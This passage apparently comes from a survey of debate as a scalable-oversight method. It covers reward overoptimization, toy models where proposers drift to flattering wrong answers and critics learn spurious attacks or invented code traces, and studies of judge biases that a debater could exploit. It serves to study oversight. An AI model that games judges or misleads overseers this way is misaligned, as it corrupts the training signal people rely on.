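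Larger proxies held up better, as did proxies trained on more data. Surprisingly, a larger language model did not overoptimize sooner, but the researchers tried only two sizes. They also warned that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their formulas might break down for models that are. Adding a KL penalty to the reward, a standard precaution, had about the same effect in their setting as stopping early. A developer would need to see the gold curve to know when to stop.

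### What more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how these curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If annotators compare $M$ pairs of responses to train the proxy, the attainable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ \mathrm{KL})}.$$

The KL part is the early rise, since $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ is $d$. The $\log M$ part caps the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. If true quality is normally distributed, the best of them is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above average. The theorem doesn't imply a decline, but a developer who keeps optimizing past the cap can gain nothing more and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

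In practice, the KL budget should instead grow with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. A hundred times as many comparisons justify only about 4.6 more units of KL. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues increased the comparisons from 600 to 300,000, and the best true reward they could reach followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, though plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, but left policy training and human preferences to future work.

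A language model prompted to act as judge has no such set of comparisons, so neither formula applies to it directly. But optimization still can't extract more information about an answer's quality than the judge can get from what it reads, and a critic gives the judge more to read.

### A game with three answers

With a critic present, a good proposer looks for the answer that does best after the worst attack. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training signal, writes this ideal as a maximum over answers $s$ of a minimum over critiques $c$, where $J$ is the judge's score:

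$$\max_s\,\min_c\; J(s,c).$$

In an invented example, a question has three possible answers. One is correct, one is plainly wrong, and one is wrong but flatters the judge, say by confirming something the judge already believes. The table gives the chance that the judge accepts each answer.

| Answer | No critic | Sound critiques | Spurious critiques | Spurious, worse case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
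| Plainly wrong | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wrong but flattering | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the flattering answer earns the highest reward. Sound critiques point out its flaw, and the correct answer earns the most instead. Spurious critiques make the judge reject almost everything. The correct answer still leads, with 0.10 against 0.05 and 0.04 for the other answers, but it doesn't lead in the worse case.

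The reweighting that Aouad and colleagues used, an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, shows how training on these rewards would change the proposer's answers. It multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the untrained proposer gives the correct answer 30% of the time, the plainly wrong one 60% and the flattering one 10%. Its accuracy then changes with $\lambda$ as follows.

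| Strength $\lambda$ | 0 | 4.4 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 30% | 43% | 5% | 0% |
| Sound critiques | 30% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Spurious critiques | 30% | 36% | 58% | 99% |
| Spurious, worse case | 30% | 30% | 28% | 2% |

The top row reproduces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Under this rule, an answer becomes more common whenever its reward is above the proposer's current average. The average starts at 0.54, so the correct answer, at 0.70, gains at first, mostly by replacing the plainly wrong one. Meanwhile, the flattering answer spreads and raises the average. Once the average passes 0.70, the correct answer becomes less common, even though the reward has not changed.

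### Why the order of the answers matters more than the verdicts

When the proposer trains without a critic, it ends up always giving the flattering answer, which is wrong, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. When it trains against the milder spurious critiques, it ends up always giving the correct answer, but the judge accepts it only 10% of the time. The judge is therefore right in only 10% of its verdicts in both cases, despite the difference in the proposer's answers.

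Judge accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what the proposer is learning. When training compares each reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, a judge that lowers every reward in the group by the same amount doesn't change the training signal. For the proposer to improve, correct answers must earn more than wrong ones. Arcadia Alignment notes in a footnote to its work on debate that proposer accuracy can rise without any rise in judge accuracy, as long as the judge's signal is informative on average.

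The size of the reward gap also matters, but it matters less in algorithms that divide by the spread of rewards within the group, which enlarges small gaps. The correct answer leads by only 0.05 under spurious critiques, compared with 0.30 under sound ones. In a group with one answer of each kind, dividing by the spread gives the correct answer a weight in the update of 1.4 under spurious critiques and 1.3 under sound ones.

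Dividing by the spread enlarges the noise along with the signal. If the judge casts eight independent votes on each answer, the correct answer gets more votes than the flattering one 84% of the time under sound critiques, and fewer 7% of the time. Under spurious critiques these figures are 43% and 17%, and the remaining 40% are ties, mostly with zero votes for each answer. The proposer can still learn from the rewards under spurious critiques, but it needs many more debates.

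The argument also depends on comparing each answer only with other answers to the same question. Suppose a right answer to a hard question gets a reward of 0.10 and a wrong answer to an easy one gets 0.30. An algorithm that compared both with the average of the whole batch, say 0.20, would push the model away from the right answer and toward the wrong one.

### When the order fails

Whether a critic leads the judge to favor the correct answer depends on how much more its critiques hurt the flattering answer than the correct one. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Without a critic, the odds that the judge accepts the flattering answer are 9, and the odds that it accepts the correct answer are 7/3, so the flattering answer's odds are about 3.9 times as high. To reverse the order, critiques must reduce the flattering answer's odds by a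 factor at least 3.9 times as large as the factor for the correct answer.

In the example, sound critiques easily overcome the judge's original bias. They divide the flattering answer's odds by 21 and the correct answer's by about 1.6, roughly a thirteenfold difference. The milder spurious critiques divide them by 171 and 21, an eightfold difference, which is also enough. In the worse case, the factors are 81 and 44. The critiques still reduce the flattering answer's odds more, but by less than a factor of two, which is too little to overcome the bias.

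A critic that attacks every answer equally well doesn't help the proposer. If its critiques divided all the odds by 20, the acceptance rates would fall to about 0.10, 0.03 and 0.31, and the flattering answer would still be accepted most often. For the critic to help, even in the milder spurious case, something in the exchange must depend on whether the answer is right. The critic might point out some real flaws along with the spurious ones, or the judge might check some of the accusations and confirm fewer of them when the answer is right.

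That remaining link with the truth can be lost in several ways. A judge that firmly believes the flattering answer may dismiss attacks on it while accepting attacks on a correct answer that it finds surprising. A long, careful solution also gives a critic more steps to misrepresent than a short, confident one. The critic may be unable to find the flaw in a wrong answer, as with the obfuscated arguments described earlier, so its case against that answer is no stronger than its case against a correct one. If the judge rejects every answer on every vote, all the answers score the same and training has no ranking to learn from.

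*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers evidence for such conditions. In tests on programming problems and visual puzzles, without any training, debate improved the judge's classification of answers for three of five model pairings and made no difference for the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's position instead of summarizing it as testimony. The judge's performance on its own did not predict which pairings would benefit.

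### The critic optimizes against the same judge

The three-answer game kept the critic's behavior fixed, but in debate training the critic learns too. Once the critic learns to expose one of the proposer's tricks, that trick stops earning reward, so the proposer's reward adapts to its behavior even though the judge stays the same.

But the critic's reward is only a proxy for naming a real flaw, and the critic can overoptimize it just as the proposer did in the single-player baseline. In the table, spurious critiques lower the acceptance of all three answers more than sound ones do, so once the critic has discovered them, the reward gives it no incentive to return to sound critiques, whichever answer it is attacking.

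The critic's incentive to mislead grows as the proposer improves. If the proposer answers three questions out of four correctly and the judge rules correctly, an honest critic loses three debates out of four, and only a misleading critique could have earned it more in those three. As self-play improves the proposer, the critic has fewer real flaws to find. Whether it learns to mislead before it runs out of them depends on whether misleading the judge or finding real flaws is easier to learn. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind that did not limit the critique's length, the critic soon won almost every debate.

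### The advantage of speaking last

Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the critic's power to moving second. The critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer must write a solution that survives any attack. A second invented game isolates this effect. The proposer has a correct solution and can write it briefly or in full, and the critic can complain of missing steps or confusing detail.

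| Chance of acceptance | "Steps are missing" | "The detail is confusing" |
|---|---|---|
| Brief version | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Full version | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If the critic sees the solution first, it picks the complaint that fits, and the proposer gets 0.2 whichever version it writes. If the critic had to choose its complaint first and the proposer could see it, the proposer would get 0.7. If neither could see the other's choice, each would do best to pick at random, and the proposer would average 0.45. The solution is correct in all three cases, so the order of speaking alone changes the proposer's reward from 0.2 to 0.7.

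Speaking last has another benefit that the table leaves out, which is that nobody answers the final speaker. If a critic speaking last invents a quotation, or miscopies a step and then refutes it, only the judge can catch the error. Letting the proposer rebut the critic would address this, but the proposer could then make unanswered claims instead. If both sides submitted closing statements without seeing each other's, neither would have the advantage of speaking last, but false claims in those statements would still go unanswered.

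Kenton and colleagues see the critic's advantage as useful because it makes the procedure conservative, since the proposer has to produce a solution that is overwhelmingly convincing from the start. The ordering argument supports them up to a point. If the advantage lowers the reward of all answers to a question equally, it does little to the proposer's training beyond making the signal noisier. But the pressure to be overwhelmingly convincing is also pressure to look unassailable, and a wrong answer can look that way too. The obvious remedy is to restrict what the critic may say, but they acknowledge that this may prevent it from explaining a subtle flaw.

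### Retraining the judge between rounds

If the trouble comes from optimizing against a judge that never changes, a developer could change the judge. In RLHF, developers can periodically collect new human feedback on the model's current outputs and train a new reward model on it. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve. Divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, with a new reward model for each. Each round contributes $(d/k)(a-b\log(d/k))$, and the sum is

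$$R=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

Retraining therefore adds $b\,d\log k$ to the true reward. With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, a single round of reinforcement learning loses all of its gain by $d\approx55$. Four rounds ($k=4$) over the same distance would end with a gain of about 19.

This is a prediction rather than a measured result, and it assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became too short. The formula also leaves the $a$ term unchanged, so retraining would not recover the part of the reward lost to ordinary noise.

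The larger assumption is that each new reward model is trained on labels from the gold model, which are correct by definition. A debate judge has no such source of correct labels on the questions where a developer would want debate. People could label a sample of the latest debates, and training on those labels would make the judge resist the tricks those people recognize. If a flattering answer also fools the people, the new judge will accept it as readily as the old one did. Gao and colleagues' experiment did not cover this gap between the labels and what people actually want.

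In the three-answer game, retraining on good labels would lower the flattering answer's score directly. It could also teach the judge to discount spurious critiques, but a judge trained on many false accusations may learn to ignore critics altogether, which would return the game to the column without a critic. Limiting this risk would require labels for both right and wrong answers. After each update, training would also start pushing the proposer and the critic toward new weaknesses in the judge.

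The evidence so far comes mostly from reward models rather than debate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes updating the evaluator along with the model as an important defense, because the model's outputs become less and less like those a fixed evaluator was trained on. It also reports that in one method, reward signals that a model generated for itself often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and external human preference data remained necessary. Other methods train the reward model and the language model as opponents, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the need for new human labels.

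Developers can also harden a reward model before using it to train a language model, by training it on inputs designed to fool it. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models trained against hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point than those trained against an ordinary one, and another language model preferred their responses. More hardening brought no clear further improvement. Because a language model judged the responses, the comparison could have missed any weakness that the judge shares with the reward models.

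*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) proposes a lighter kind of update. A separate language model reads the outputs that training is currently reinforcing, looks for signs of exploitation, and adds each pattern it finds to a list of behaviors to penalize. A judge then checks later outputs against the list. The first model does some of a critic's work, but it describes patterns across many outputs instead of arguing that a particular one should be rejected.

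Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than repeated updates to the reward model, because debate helps the judge by using the abilities of the model in training, which grow with the model. They did not compare the two directly, but one of their side experiments suggests that a frozen judge can hold back training. They trained the critic's model on solutions from a fixed proposer, using the correct answers to set the reward. The model learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its first assessment.

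## How language-model judges err in debates between untrained debaters

Experimenters can count a judge's errors before training by prompting existing models to debate questions with known answers. Nobody has rewarded these debaters for misleading the judge, so the errors are roughly those a judge would make at the start of a training run. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal made a detailed count of this kind in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026).

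### Five pairs of models

The study paired a stronger debater with a weaker judge in five combinations. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems, where an answer is right if the program passes hidden tests. The other two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, each of which shows a few example grids of colored cells and asks for a new grid that follows the same rule. One copy of the debater wrote an answer, and a second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. Both then gave speeches in two rounds, and the judge decided whether to accept the answer. In the programming debates, the critic was told that it would lose if it disagreed with an answer the judge accepted.

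The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer with no opponent. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages one score for right answers and one for wrong answers:

$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac12\left(\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}+\frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN}\right).$$

In the larger Qwen pair, the proposer solved 73.7% of the problems. A judge that accepted everything would have had a macro-F1 of 0.42, because its F1 for wrong answers would be zero. Under consultancy, the actual judge accepted a wrong answer on 16.0% of problems and rejected a right one on 3.5%, for a macro-F1 of about 0.69. Debate cut false acceptances to 8.7%, left false rejections at 3.4%, and raised macro-F1 to 0.83. The same rates imply the MCC rose from about 0.44 to 0.67.

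| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Critic's lead over judge | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +19 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | +14.0 | +16 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | ARC | +15.7 | +12 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −6 | 82% | 31% |
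| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +1 | 67% | 53% |

The gains are in macro-F1 points. The first three are statistically significant, and the last two are indistinguishable from zero. With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points, so the benefit for the first three pairs ranges from about 7 to 16 points.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

The critic's lead in the table, calculated from the published error rates, is its macro-F1 as a classifier of the proposer's answers minus the judge's when the judge reads the answer alone. Debate helped the three pairs with a large lead. Models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, and this was true of the debater in all five pairs, so it can't explain why only three benefited. (The paper describes the gpt-oss critic as only slightly worse than its judge, though its error rates imply a gap of about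 six points.)

In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's classification, including its mistakes. A developer might then ask why not use the critic's opinion directly as the reward. The reason to keep a separate judge is that a critic in training is rewarded based on the verdict, but these critics had not been trained that way.

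Debate helped the better judge less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The score under debate hardly changed, and the gain shrank because the larger judge made fewer mistakes without a critic.

### Testimony and verification

The second condition concerns whether the judge verifies the critique, by tracing the program or testing the proposed rule, or treats it as testimony, by summarizing what each side said and deciding whom to believe. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judge checked less often once a critic joined, and for gpt-oss the rate fell from 82% to 31%.

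*When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example of each. In the first, a program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The program rejected a request only if $s$ was less than $n$ or too large, but the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$. When the judge saw only the solution, it retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out the correct minimum. The judge rederived this minimum, tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, found that no such tree exists, and rejected the program.

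In the second, the program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output was 1. The critic named that input but misreported what the program printed. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table of checks that showed the program handling zero as a special case. The program contained no such case, but the judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

The checking rates come from Claude Opus's labels on samples of 51 to 89 verdicts for each programming pair and format, and no person verified those labels. The two conditions can't be separated with only five pairs, because both held in three pairs and neither held in the other two. The three pairs where they held were also the most capable. The pattern does fit the contrast in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

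### Which error does more harm

Debate helped the successful pairs mainly by reducing false acceptances, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections changed by less than 3. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more important improvement for training because a false rejection only withholds a reward that the proposer deserved.

The larger Qwen judge accepted about 95% of right answers in both formats, but it accepted 61% of wrong answers after consultancy and 33% after debate. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was therefore 34 points in consultancy and 62 points in debate. Extra false rejections would narrow that gap just as extra false acceptances would, so on average the two errors are more alike than the argument suggests. They differ under training because a proposer can shift toward a kind of wrong answer that the judge reliably accepts,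 but it gains nothing when the judge wrongly rejects an answer. A critic rewarded for rejections gains a great deal from those wrongful rejections.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that experimenters should measure such a gap instead of judge accuracy. Their gap is the difference between the log probability the judge gives to a model's answer when the model argues for the truth and when it argues for a falsehood. A judge that believes whatever it hears has a gap of zero. It would still look highly accurate today if debaters chose their own sides, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right side more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems. In a small test with 100 questions, debate had a wider gap than the other protocols they tried.

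Some apparent judge errors are errors in the answer key. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate and 30% after reading the program alone. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and an automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. One test required three files in the same folder to have the same name.

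### Judges that check and get it wrong

Debate looked less promising in 2024, when Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro models debate nine sets of two-choice questions. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three sets, the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge. On those sets, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than answering alone, but judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

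In the other six sets, nothing was hidden from the judge. On the five without images, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate with debate than when answering alone, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were both less accurate with debate. This roughly fits the two conditions, since Gemma was probably too weak to use the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. But these debaters had assigned sides, and Elasky and colleagues warn that their diagnosis does not transfer cleanly to that format.

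Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of logic exercises that give a few premises ("Fae is a cat") and ask what follows. The judge's own logical errors caused 11 of those failures, and poor debating by the honest side caused only one. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. These are failures of judgment, like the earlier example with the number 91, rather than obfuscated arguments.

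The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and had more varied causes. Six questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two more, it drew an inattentive judge's focus to one part of the question. The judge made a logical error in only one of the twelve.

Telling a judge to think harder does not reliably make it more accurate. When the 2024 judges had to reason step by step before ruling, their accuracy stayed the same or fell. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weak judges were trusting their own reasoning over better reasoning from the debaters. A similar problem appeared in the 2026 experiments, where the original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and to find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program. The Qwen judge sometimes made one up. In one case both debaters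 correctly approved a program, but the judge claimed that a line would corrupt a list, overlooking the condition just above it that prevented this. Removing the skeptical instructions raised this judge's macro-F1 under consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77, which is why the gain from debate shrank. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because it began to produce badly formatted verdicts.

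### Biases a debater could use

A judge that treats arguments as testimony needs some basis for deciding whom to believe, and researchers have measured judges' reliance on several bad ones. Most of these studies had judges score or compare answers outside a debate, so the results are evidence of which weaknesses exist, not of how much a debater could gain by exploiting them.

*Length.* In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two Gemini judges and a Llama judge preferred answers padded with filler, scoring 0.24 to 0.44 on a measure where zero means no preference. A Claude judge slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested, but it used only one benchmark and one rubric. The 2024 debates limited debaters to 150 words a turn, partly to contain this bias.

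A language-model judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping two answers reversed 32% of a small Qwen judge's verdicts and 12 to 15% of those of stronger MiniMax judges. Kenton and colleagues often saw more position bias in debates than in their other formats. Experimenters can randomize the order when both debaters have assigned answers, but not when one critiques the other's solution, because the critic has to read the solution first. A judge that favors the last speaker would then always favor the critic.

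A confident tone can sway a judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate's wording more assertive shifted the probability of the outcome toward that candidate by 0.04 to 0.11 with an ordinary judge prompt, but by no more than 0.02 with another. Confidence is also a poor guide to who is right. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked ten models to privately rate their chances of winning during policy debates. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones, although only one side can win.

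Claimed authority can sway judges. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), the experimenters labeled each text with a supposed author, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, labels naming a human and a language model shifted verdicts by 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22 for a Gemini judge. A debater can claim authority for itself by saying that it is an expert or that it ran the code. Judges sometimes defer to claimed authority even after checking the facts. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with database access confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived safely, but still failed the work in deference to a false "expert" assessment.

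The evidence conflicts on whether judges prefer their own outputs. Every judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten judges rated their own selections higher, but no significant preference remained after allowing for the quality of the selections. In self-play, both debaters come from the same model, so this bias would not obviously favor either side, but it could make a judge related to that model too ready to accept reasoning that resembles its own.

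These problems have not clearly lessened in newer models. Across twelve bias tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median 2026 language-model judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

A debater may be able to mislead a judge without using any tricks. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgments about images by about as much as deliberate persuasion did. On the ARC puzzles, letting the Opus proposer explain its answer made both right and wrong answers more convincing. False rejections fell from 21.0% of puzzles to 2.5%, but false acceptances rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

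### How reward could make a rare error common

Elasky and colleagues did no training, and they note that training on better verdicts doesn't guarantee a better model. Training might also help debate in ways their experiments could not detect, since critics could learn to find more flaws and rebuttals could become more useful. In the successful pairs, rebuttals changed only 1 to 6% of verdicts.

Training on debate verdicts could also make errors that are now rare more common. The critics wrongly attacked a right answer on only 1 to 2% of the ARC puzzles and 3 to 11% of the programming problems. In most of the wrong attacks on programs, the critic had simulated the code incorrectly. One critic skipped a line that lowered a counter, reported the wrong output, and repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. A judge that can't run the program can find a false trace convincing.

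These critics followed instructions that discouraged unfounded attacks. More generally, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues observe that such experiments depend on current models acting out honesty or deception when prompted. A critic rewarded with $1-r$ would have an incentive to repeat whichever false traces worked.

Suppose that 5% of critiques of right answers contain an invented trace, and that the judge rejects a right answer 60% of the time when the critique contains one and 5% of the time otherwise. The judge then wrongly rejects about 8% of right answers, which an experimenter might find tolerable. If the reweighting rule from the three-answer game is applied to the critic, with rejection as the reward and a strength of 10, invented traces grow from 5% to 93% of critiques. False rejections rise to 56%, even though the judge is no easier to fool with any given trace.

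## How human judges err in debates

Irving and colleagues wanted verdicts to reflect human judgment even if a model did most of the judging, so it matters how often and why people misjudge debates. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues collected 154 debates in which people played every role for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team.

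Each debate concerned two possible answers to a question about a science fiction story. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge short excerpts that the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge commented, gave a probability for each answer, and either stopped or accepted a small penalty for another round. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued, the advantage disappeared (78% for debate and 80% for consultancy), partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

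### What went wrong in the mistaken verdicts

Michael and colleagues read the debates that judges got wrong and tagged the causes, allowing several per debate. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 24 mistaken verdicts, so the last column gives the approximate count for each cause.

| Cause | Share of mistaken debates | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater left important evidence unused | 46% | 11 |
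| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
| Dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Honest debater didn't engage with the opponent | 21% | 5 |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4 |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 2 |

Stopping too early is easy to fix. The researchers suggest requiring judges to wait another round after the first round or after they change their minds. They also expect more skilled debaters to leave less evidence unused, which is one reason they are optimistic about debate with stronger AI systems. But they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would also become more skilled.

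Better debating by the honest side would help less in the nine debates where the judge missed a clear argument from that side. Training debaters to win would also reward them for finding false intuitions like those behind seven of the mistakes. Michael and colleagues couldn't rule out dishonest strategies that their debaters had missed, and thought that finding them would take much stronger optimization than people can provide.

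### Adding rhetoric on purpose

Rhetoric contributed to only two of those mistakes, but nobody had designed the speeches to exploit particular biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) designed speeches to do so in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in each of four detective stories with known culprits. Each side gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers told the debaters to stick to the facts of the story.

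For each story the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 versions in which one side used a rhetorical technique, for 68 debates in all. They tested four techniques:

- *Anchoring* keeps returning to a fact from the opening speech and asks whether the other side has overcome it.
- *Fallacies* include straw men, false dilemmas and five other kinds of faulty reasoning.
- *Jargon* restates ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
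- *Verbosity* makes the case longer by adding a second reason with its own supporting facts.

The judges were 369 people recruited online. Each read one debate without seeing the story, then chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. They received $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct choice. The table shows how far each technique shifted their choices toward the side that used it.

| Technique | Shift in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
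|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four pooled | +8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the pooled effect is statistically significant. The data can't show that any one technique works, or that one works better than another.

The pooled figure is about half the gap between how often participants chose the first speaker when that side used a technique (66.9%) and when the second speaker did (49.7%). In ordinary debates, they chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Compared with ordinary debates, then, the techniques gained the first speaker nothing but gained the second speaker 21 points. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so chance may explain some of this difference, but the pooled figure hides it because it is calculated as if the techniques helped both sides equally.

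### Does the title claim too much?

The title claims more than the experiment shows. When Liu and colleagues added a rhetorical technique to one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out a straw man or translate jargon.

The researchers also tested each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model switched toward the manipulated side and none switched away. They regenerated the rest. This is a mild form of optimization against a judge, and notably, the effect carried over from models to people. The 8.6-point figure is therefore an estimate for manipulations that had already worked on at least one model. The verbosity result has a further problem, because the longer case contained an extra reason and extra facts, which a sensible judge might give some weight.

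Going by the published rates, participants also identified the culprit correctly in only about 51% of the ordinary debates, no better than guessing. Accuracy in the manipulated debates was also about 51%, because the techniques helped the truthful side as often as the other. Participants were right roughly 60% of the time when the truthful side used a technique and 43% when its opponent did. No participants judged the case without a debate, so the experiment can't show whether the debates helped.

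Liu and colleagues are more cautious in the text than in the title. They write that debate "is not a hopeless endeavor" and say that they did not study whether such techniques emerge through training. Training on verdicts would reward any technique that wins debates, though in self-play both debaters might learn the same technique and cancel out some of its effect. The study did not test this, because none of its debates had both sides using a technique.

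They also report that people were more accurate when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). This would be a weak basis for choosing a speaking order, because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories. Among participants who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another.

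Warning judges about rhetoric may not help much. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly named the side using a technique. Those who did chose that side less often than other participants (48% against 63%), but were no better at finding the culprit. Nearly half of the people who read an ordinary debate also said they noticed bias.

Telling judges to focus on physical evidence looks promising for one story but not for another. In a story about a stolen necklace, the culprit's heels had left marks in the carpet. Among participants who explained their choice, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. One person who got it wrong was impressed that the innocent colonel's baggy suit had large pockets. But in a story about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence were right slightly less often than those who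 didn't.

### Correcting a wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a more encouraging result. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics. They recruited participants so that roughly half held mistaken beliefs about the topic. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

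In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of 92 participants rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where a persuasive model argued without an opponent, the accuracy of 80 participants went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

An accuracy of 57.6% is low, and with 92 participants it isn't clearly better than guessing. The changes of mind are better evidence that debate helped. Of the 54 participants who started with the false statement, 19 (35%) switched to the true one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the true statement (11%) switched to the false one. If the debates had merely unsettled people, the two rates should have been similar.

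Some of the lies may have been easy to catch. The dishonest debater had to defend a broad false claim as well as a specific one. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, it had to claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while its opponent could cite Concorde. The debaters were also told to argue for assigned statements and weren't trained on verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would judge lies selected because they win debates.

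The difference between these results and those of Liu and colleagues may come as much from the questions debated as from the rhetoric. A factual claim about Concorde can settle a dispute over supersonic flight. In the detective stories, both sides used true facts that supported competing explanations, and participants could not check the full story. The judges in the 2023 experiment, who did best, could ask questions and demand more evidence.

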